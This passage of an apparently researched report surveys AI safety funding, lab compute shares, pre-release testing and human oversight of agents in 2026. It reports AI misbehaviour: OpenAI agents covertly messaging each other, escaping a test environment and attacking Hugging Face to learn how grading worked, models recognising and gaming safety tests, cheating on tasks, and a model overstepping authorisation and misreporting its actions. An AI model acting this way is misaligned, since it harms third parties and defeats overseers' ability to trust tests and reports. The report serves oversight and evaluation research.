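| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100m | Target |
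| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly grants already recommended |
| Seven others | $32m | $138m | Mixed |
| Total | $566m | $1.85bn | |

Going by the totals, giving has more than tripled in a year, which is a doubling time of seven months. Actual growth is probably slower, because the table compares grants already made with planned giving, and some of the plans cover more than AI.

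Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided 72% of the 2025 total, and most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its public grant lists for the two relevant funds showed only $287 million for 2026 by mid-October. Manifund found three awards missing from the lists, worth about $240 million together. If these are all of Coefficient's grants for the year, the 13 funders' total falls to about $1.38 billion and the doubling time lengthens to a little over nine months. Coefficient may well make more grants before the end of December, but other funders may miss their targets.

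Some money also appears in the table twice. Coefficient, for example, supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. Adding up what recipients announce would also count some money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to one research organisation from several funders, including three in the table.

Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The $409 million for 2025 is about nine times as much, but the two figures are hard to compare because the 2025 one includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* reports that 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. Funders were therefore paying for a lot of testing while conference papers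 on dangerous capabilities were still rare.

### Governments

The UK plans to spend £60 million a year on its AI Security Institute until 2029/30, according to the science and technology department, DSIT. The institute's 2025/26 budget was £66 million. A flat budget buys less each year as prices rise, and the models the institute tests are improving quickly.

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research elsewhere. The UK government put the project's funds at more than £27 million for some 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. Taxpayers provide only part of this, since OpenAI contributed £5.6 million and other companies and philanthropic funders also support the project. In the US, two government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per award for a year's research on subjects such as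 interpretability and control.

These sums are small compared with the largest private donations. Manifund reports that in October the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, in computing power rather than cash.

### AI companies' own spending

No leading AI company appears to publish a safety budget in money, but Anthropic's share-sale prospectus gives an idea of its overall resources. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. Much of that compute will serve customers, and the payments presumably run over many years, so the total is not a research budget. At its third-quarter rate, the company takes in $1.85 billion of revenue in about ten days.

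Companies may therefore be a larger source of money for safety than philanthropy. If a company spent $10 billion a year on compute for research and development (R&D) and used 6% of it for safety, that share would be worth $600 million, more than the 13 funders gave in 2025. The $10 billion is hypothetical, but the 6% comes from the best direct measurement so far.

Anthropic published that measurement on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a few days after its chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company chose to track compute partly because it is one of the easier inputs to verify.

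IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July went to safety research. Anthropic called the estimate conservative because the safety share left out work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Safety research could therefore account for more than 6% of staff time or money.

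Press reports agree on the 6% figure but disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for R&D that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all R&D compute that goes to AI-driven work, in which case it would not measure safety work.

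One week is too short to show a trend, because a company's total compute use rises during training runs and falls afterwards. If safety researchers use six units every week, and the company uses 100 units a week in total during a training run and 50 between runs, safety's share moves between 6% and 12% without any change in safety work. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 six weeks after the week it measured, so a training run may have lowered the figure, though training may have finished before that week. Other companies may also divide their compute differently.

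The company also measured itself, with a method it regards as a prototype. For better data, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that companies should regularly report how much compute goes to AI R&D, safety research and outside customers. Independent auditors would check that the disclosed compute was used as reported and that the company had no other compute. Repeated reports would show a trend if the definitions stayed the same. Outsiders already estimate each major developer's compute, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains, but they divide it only between R&D and running finished models.

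### OpenAI's 20% and the call for a third

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to safety. Its new Superalignment team was to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company disbanded the team less than a year later. Fortune (2024) cited about six people familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total compute never came close to 20%. A New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew in April 2026, put the team's share at around 1 to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

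How far OpenAI fell short depends on what it promised. Quartz reported that, according to one person who spoke to Fortune, the company never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. OpenAI later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety, which would let it count compute that other teams used.

The pledge was also a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's total kept growing. If the total had doubled a year later, 5% of the old total would have been 2.5% of the new one. If OpenAI owed the team 5% of the old total each year, 1 to 2% of the new total would then have been 40% to 80% of that year's share. If it owed 20% of the old total each year, the team would have received 10% to 20% of its share. Under either reading, the refused requests and old hardware suggest that the company gave the team low priority.

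*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Safety's share of Anthropic's research compute, 6%, would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third. But the proposal was about budgets, which include salaries, and it covered ethics as well as safety, so the 6% does not measure how far Anthropic is from meeting it.

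The one-third figure reflects priorities more than an estimate of the work required. A company could keep pace with much less if safety problems turn out to be easy, but even a third would be too little if they are hard enough.

### A fixed share of a growing total

Safety research can get more compute every year even if its share of a developer's compute never rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic were both adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

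Suppose a company's research compute triples in a year while safety's share falls from 6% to 4%. Safety researchers then have twice as much compute as before, and everyone else has slightly more than three times as much. The doubling should matter most to someone running a fixed set of experiments on an existing model, but safety's smaller share may matter more to a team trying to build safeguards before the next model arrives, since the extra capability research could bring that model sooner.

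Compute for safety research may not keep growing at today's pace. Epoch AI expects that the top developers could hold a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would tie the growth of their compute more closely to chip production. Safety compute could then maintain its current growth only if companies gave it a larger share of their compute.

### What counts as safety spending

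Much of the work on a model makes it both safer and more useful. For instance, training a coding agent not to reward hack removes a kind of dishonesty and gives customers code that does what they asked for. Suppose a company uses 6% of its research compute for work that only improves safety, 14% for work that improves both safety and capability, and 80% for work that only improves capability. It could truthfully report that 6% or 20% of its compute goes to safety, and if it were under pressure to reach a target, it would have a reason to choose the larger number.

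Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capability work in a way that companies could not easily exploit. They want experts to be able to agree on how the definition applies, and they want it to work even if companies rename or rearrange projects. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would be simplest, but they prefer to exempt some narrowly defined safety work so that companies could use their remaining compute to make models safer. In doubtful cases they would rather label harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They also think activities needing very little compute can go in either category without much effect.

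That bias makes sense for a limit on capability research, where a loophole could defeat the purpose. Used as a measure, the same definition would undercount safety work, as Anthropic's exclusion of mixed work probably does.

The share of compute that goes to safety also depends on whether it is measured against a company's total compute or only its R&D compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates its proposal with a hypothetical company that uses 4% of its total compute, or about 6% of its R&D compute, for R&D unrelated to capability. Safeguard classifiers use another 4% of the total, so counting them as safety would double its share of total compute to 8%.

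Safety spending can fall because safety work has succeeded. Anthropic's newer classifiers need about 96% less compute than the originals, an improvement that would appear in a budget as a spending cut.

### What limits safety work now

Money has become less of a constraint, at least for organisations that can take large grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended about $63 million, according to Manifund. In September, Coefficient began looking for people to start new safety organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million. This suggests that existing organisations could not use all the money it wanted to give. The $566 million for 2025 comes to about $500,000 for each of the 1,100 people in that year's headcount, and companies and governments were already paying many of them.

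Small projects still struggle to get money. A funding round run by grantmaking.ai, a new initiative within Manifund, received 581 applications and supported 33 of them with $1 million. Reviewers had endorsed 91 applications. Funding the other 58 at the same average grant would have cost less than $1.8 million, a small sum for the largest funders. Part of the difficulty may be a shortage of people to assess applications. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example, expects to give away $40 million this year with the equivalent of about one full-time employee.

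Extra money also does little in the short term to relieve the shortage of senior researchers that the fellowship programmes have run into.

Whether compute is a constraint depends on the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how labour and compute combine in AI research:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, and doubling compute alone raises it by 37%. A company could double progress by doubling both, or by increasing labour about three and a half times. The exponents are one researcher's assumptions about capability research. In safety research that needs less compute, the exponent on C would be smaller and extra researchers would matter more.

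Some safety experiments are cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine AI agents carried out one research project with about $18,000 of compute. Training large models to compare alignment methods costs far more. Safety researchers inside a company also depend on managers for chips that could go to a product team instead, as the Superalignment team found. More philanthropic funding elsewhere would not have helped that team.

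Outside researchers also need access to the models. A grant can pay for chips, but companies can still refuse to share unreleased weights or internal records. Even METR had to accept heavy redactions in its October study of Anthropic, though it kept the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information.

Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk-assessment teams'. If other developers did the same, access would be less of an obstacle to outside evaluation, but the evaluators would have to come from the same small pool of experienced researchers.

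## How much of what is released gets tested

Better access lets evaluators examine a model more closely, but other models also need testing, and evaluators need to look for the right risks and have enough time. The results are useful only if the model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. Testing can improve in one of these respects and get worse in another. For instance, a company might test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons but never test how its agents behave in large groups.

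The International AI Safety Report 2026, which had input from more than 100 experts in over 30 countries, concluded that methods for testing AI and managing its risks had not kept pace with a year of rapid progress. According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, the report also found that pre-deployment tests increasingly failed to reflect how systems behave in real use. These expert judgements describe a trend but don't measure how much goes untested.

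### How many models and agents evaluators reach

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a rough count of outside testing. It covers research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years, or about 15 a year. In September 2026 alone, Anthropic and OpenAI released four models. Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* announced two faster and cheaper models later that month. At 15 a year, the institute would need more than three months to study four models.

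Some of that work would carry over from one model to another. OpenAI trained Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's, so evaluators who know Astra well already know something about the other two. But other companies also release models, and the institute's 30 systems may include some it studied only after release.

AISI also relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make them share a model. They still consider it highly effective, because it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar organisations. These will widen coverage only if they test different models or risks, since all 11 institutes could easily want to examine the same few frontier models.

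Counting models gives an obscure model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. If evaluators test ten models out of 100, and those ten handle 90% of all use, coverage is 10% by model and 90% by use. Coverage by use is more relevant to everyday mistakes, but coverage by model may matter more for deliberate misuse, because somebody planning an attack can look for an untested model.

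AI agents are too numerous to test individually. OpenAI's usage data suggest that two million people each manage at least three Codex agents at the same time at some point in the week, which would mean at least six million agents from one product. Testing the model they share covers only part of the risk. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, points out that most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that deploy systems they did not build. Those companies would have to do much of the remaining testing.

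### Which risks the tests cover

Tests cover dangerous skills best. AISI's research and Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 both include cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, where an evaluator can set a task and see whether the model completes it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has decided in advance how it will respond to some results. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks, has a "Critical" level for cyber skills. A model reaches it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at that level, so it needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

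It is harder to test how a model will behave than what it can do. An agent that is able to break into a server may never try, or may try only when it gets stuck on something else. Companies have begun testing this behaviour. OpenAI, for example, checks whether agents stay within the limits a user has authorised and whether they report truthfully what they did. It also tests how agents respond to a warning or restriction they come across during a long task.

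Nobody can say what percentage of risks these tests cover, because there is no complete list of risks. Harm that builds up over months of ordinary use is particularly easy to miss. A test that takes an afternoon won't reveal whether a chatbot gradually makes a lonely user more isolated. Tests of single agents also reveal little about what happens when hundreds of them can communicate, which became a serious problem for OpenAI in July.

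### Days instead of weeks

Some outside testers told Axios in late July that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and it limited how many requests they could make. Larger tests were also using more and more computing power. These complaints came from an unstated number of people, several of them anonymous, so they don't establish how common the problem is. But testers have a reason to stay quiet, because they depend on the companies for future access.

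Even the better-documented testing periods are short. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, about a fifth of the roughly ten weeks between successive versions of Anthropic's models. A tester with only three days would have about 4% of that interval. OpenAI released three models in September, and testing them one after another for ten business days each would have taken six weeks.

Sharing access can further reduce how much each tester gets done. METR's main collection had about 230 tasks, and it usually gave a model at least six attempts at each, for a total of at least 1,380 or so. Suppose a company allows 200 attempts a day. One tester could finish in about a week, but four testers sharing that limit equally would need about four weeks. In three days, each of the four could complete only 150 attempts, or about 11% of the total. They could try most of the tasks once and have little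 idea which results were luck, or repeat a few tasks and skip the rest.

Testing also takes longer as models become able to do longer tasks. The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, it needs almost seven hours for one attempt at a 27-hour task and can make about 50 attempts in a row in two weeks. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, an attempt at the equivalent task would take nearly three days by late 2027, and the agent could make only five in two weeks. Running many attempts at once would help, if the company allows it.

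Some tests have become expensive for reasons unrelated to computing power. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that builds evaluations, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that to do this responsibly the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company dismissed the problem and suggested letting its model search for new flaws on the open internet, which would have put the owners of the software at risk.

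Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks the testing windows are short, the connections limited and the costs high because the arrangement is voluntary. "You have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. A legal right to test models would give evaluators more bargaining power over time and access, but it would not make the tests cheaper.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test with a fixed set of questions stops being informative once the best models answer nearly all of them correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, 99% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The next model could be twice as skilled at attacking software and still score 100% on ExploitBench.

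A test of a dangerous skill is reassuring only when the model fails it. When models failed most of the tasks, their low scores were some evidence that they were not yet dangerous. A perfect score is good evidence that a model has at least the skill the test requires, but it does not show how much more skilled the model is. Evaluators then need a harder test to provide reassurance, and a new model may be ready by the time they have built it.

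High scores can also be misleading. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training on it. Cisco built its own test for its new security models because it found existing ones inadequate, but the test is private, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare Cisco's models with other companies' models. Kinniment and colleagues also concluded in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

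A related weakness of alignment tests is that a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed after training. Good results on those tests are stronger evidence because the tests cannot have influenced the training. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

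If a model fails in 1% of cases, the chance that 300 independent test runs reveal no failure is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Evaluators who see 300 runs without a failure can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, an agent that carries out thousands of tasks a day would fail dozens of times daily. Three thousand runs without a failure would lower the limit to about 0.1%, but only if the test tasks resemble the real ones and the model behaves the same way on both.

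### Models that recognise a test

Models often notice that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they usually detect it in the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models. The finding comes from the lab Neo Research. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 among the models concerned.

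Models can learn to reason about whether they are being tested without anyone training them to do so on purpose. OpenAI found that o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025, and newer models reasoned more often about how a scenario was set up as they went through reinforcement learning meant only to improve capability. A model rewarded for passing automated checks may well benefit from working out what the check is. OpenAI also acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

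A simple formula shows how much this could distort a result:

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × p + r × q

Here r is the share of tests the model recognises, p is its failure rate in real use, and q is its failure rate when it recognises a test. The formula assumes that tests the model does not recognise measure p accurately. Suppose p is 2% and q is 0, so the model never fails a test it recognises. If r rises from 0 to 90% between one version and the next, the measured failure rate falls tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, even though the failure rate in real use is still 2%.

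Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar decisions from real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task met a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, an agent might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and ignore a warning that it would have respected when working on a customer's files.

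Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose of the test shifted their results substantially in one direction, and telling them a wrong purpose shifted the results in the other. The results therefore depended on the purpose these models attributed to the test. This is reassuring about six models in one kind of test, but to correct a score, evaluators would need to estimate both how often a model recognises a test and what purpose it then attributes to it.

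A small experiment on Anthropic's latest public model suggests otherwise. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher who writes as peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so it may have worked like the statements of purpose in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

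Across a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next best model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Some of this improvement is probably real, but Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task that peralice gave it. A low cheating rate on tasks that look like traps is therefore weak evidence of how often a model cheats on other tasks.

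OpenAI now supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use and by having AI agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model in internal use is doing real work, so there are fewer signs of a test for it to detect. But if tests become less reliable, developers will have to rely more on monitoring, which also has problems.

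The same article says AISI warns that monitoring is developing too slowly to keep up with progress in models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more specifically that several of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI system are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight* had used 25 interviews with experts to set out how this might happen. By December the institute had test results, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

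### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The model mainly responsible was an experimental one that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble started during training in May and June, when agents that should have worked separately found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the people who later handled the resulting security problem did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the affected system in early July, and the tests resumed.

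The agents re-established contact by 8 July. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI had allowed the models far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and the agents used it to try increasingly risky approaches instead of giving up. Between about 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

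METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, investigated the attack at OpenAI's request. They identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Most had already found a way to get the answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained that way. But OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check for cheating, so the break-in could not have improved their results. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others.

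OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI received an internal alert on 19 July, linked the break-in to its models on 20 July and admitted responsibility on 21 July. It already monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but had not switched that monitoring on for these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

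A rule that every model must pass a safety test before release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had no plans to release the experimental model and the harm happened during testing. In comments quoted by Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm". He and others want outsiders to test models during training. UK AISI reached a similar view in October. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, particularly because risks now emerge during development. Earlier testing does not provide protection by itself, though, because someone has to contain and watch the model during the test.

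The incident also shows how much a result depends on the test conditions. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to learn what the models could do. It later measured how often a model attacks computer infrastructure during the same cybersecurity test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. Evaluators who tested only the finished product might have concluded that the model was fairly safe, while researchers inside OpenAI were running it without that protection. The two conditions need separate tests, and OpenAI built its test for infrastructure attacks only after the incident.

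### When a test stops a release

Two months later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said that it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*). One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately.

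This is good evidence that alignment tests can detect a problem and that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss because of one. It is also evidence against relying on results from earlier versions. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with its *Safety overview* (2026) only 25 days before, and a successor with nearly the same name was worse on both measures. Evaluators who assumed the old results still applied would have missed the decline.

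However, OpenAI set the passing threshold and ran the tests itself, and a company that fails a test can train another version and try again. If each unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Retraining may also fix the fault, in which case the later pass is genuine. Outsiders could better judge whether it did if companies published every failed attempt along with the one that passed. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

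Outside evaluators have also begun to work more closely with the companies and to get access to much more than a finished model. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of what agents did, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their work did not cover the warning signs in May or the slow response after the attack.

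METR's October assessment of Anthropic examined a company's internal evidence in more depth. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. Access did not settle every question, because much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain how to combine it.

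Anthropic's plan to host evaluators from several organisations could let them do more than a ten-day window allows. They could follow a model through training, observe it in internal use, where there are fewer signs of a test, and ask for a second round of tests after engineers repair a fault. The arrangement would still cover only one developer, and the evaluators would have no more access to the agents that Anthropic's customers build.

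## Who watches AI systems in use

Testers never see most of the agents that companies and customers build, so safety depends heavily on who is watching when one goes wrong. A person or a program can check an action before the agent carries it out, or review the record afterwards. Either way, there is more to check as the number of agents grows and as they work faster.

### How many reviewers full coverage would take

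Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 50 actions an hour, and a reviewer can check 60 actions an hour. Checking all 50,000 actions an hour would require 833 reviewers on duty. If the agents work day and night and each reviewer works 40 hours a week, the company would have to employ about 3,500. Tripling the number of agents would triple the number of reviewers needed, so a is 1 in the condition for keeping pace.

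Reviewing a 1% sample means checking 500 actions an hour, which takes about eight reviewers. This is enough to find common faults. If one action in 1,000 contains the same mistake, the agents make it 50 times an hour and the reviewers see it about once every two hours. They can then have it fixed for every agent. The accuracy of an estimated error rate depends mainly on how many actions the reviewers check, so eight reviewers could measure the error rate of 10,000 agents about as well as that of 1,000. For this purpose, a is close to 0.

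But a sample offers almost no protection against a single disastrous action. If an agent deletes a company's backups, reviewers have a 1% chance of looking at that action, and they may look too late. A 20-step break-in has an 18% chance of having at least one step in the sample, though that step may look harmless by itself. A company can do better by always checking certain actions, such as deletions and payments, and sampling the rest.

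*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) goes further, arguing that people should check decisions rather than changes, because decisions are much rarer. Automatic checks would handle everything mechanical and take so little effort that nobody would skip them under pressure. If one action in 500 involved a real decision, the 1,000 agents would produce 100 decisions an hour, and about eight reviewers could spend five minutes on each. However, someone or something has to recognise which actions involve a decision, and if an agent failed to recognise one, no person would review it.

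### How carefully people check

The arithmetic also holds only if reviewers pay attention. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and that people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless.

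A later Anthropic trial with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an article by the software vendor Unless, reports that human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the automated check's advantage would be smaller in practice if it also blocked many harmless commands. Still, the gap is large, and Anthropic has made the automated mode the default.

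People may defer to agents even on questions that call for expert judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. The two options were equally good, so analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. Following reasonable advice is not a mistake, and the trial did not test whether the analysts would have accepted a bad recommendation. The result suggests that an expert's approval is a much less independent check than it appears.

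Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse over time, because extended use of AI weakens the critical thinking that oversight requires. Guidelines tell users to audit and double-check an agent's work, but the software gives them hardly any ways to do so. Mitchell et al. want developers to design agents around what overseers need, and organisations to help people keep their skills. In *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, Neely (2026) recalls a similar observation from 1983 by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge: as automation improves, its operators get less practice for the moments when they have to step in.

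Even Anthropic's staff cannot read everything their agents produce. Doing so would take even non-technical employees more than half their working week, according to the company's study of its own workforce, reported in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026). The 80% is the share of an interactive session that the agent spends waiting for a person, though Neely points out that this measure can count someone going home for the night as a bottleneck. The study also found that the share of agent sessions spent on managing other agents, writing their standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months. Anthropic is evidently using agents to do some of the checking that its staff have no time for.

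### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what happens to review when AI increases output. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

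He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI. They then subtracted the change in output over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as pressure from the new target. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect of AI is uncertain.

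Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5-fold to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers cannot tell how much of it was due to AI.

The total number of pull requests grew even faster, increasing 3.1-fold and doubling about every eight months. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, doubling in about two years, so each reviewer had twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If these changes happened over the same period as the rise in volume, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before.

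Human reviews also became more superficial. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. By that measure, careful human review grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, and the extra code got a quick approval or an automated check.

Even so, code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

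One explanation is that the automated reviewers caught the faults. Another is that reversals are too crude a measure, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and fewer people were reading the code. A security flaw might go unnoticed for years. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that slower damage remains possible. Human review did not keep up with the volume. We don't know whether human and automated review together did, because nobody measured how many serious faults got past both.

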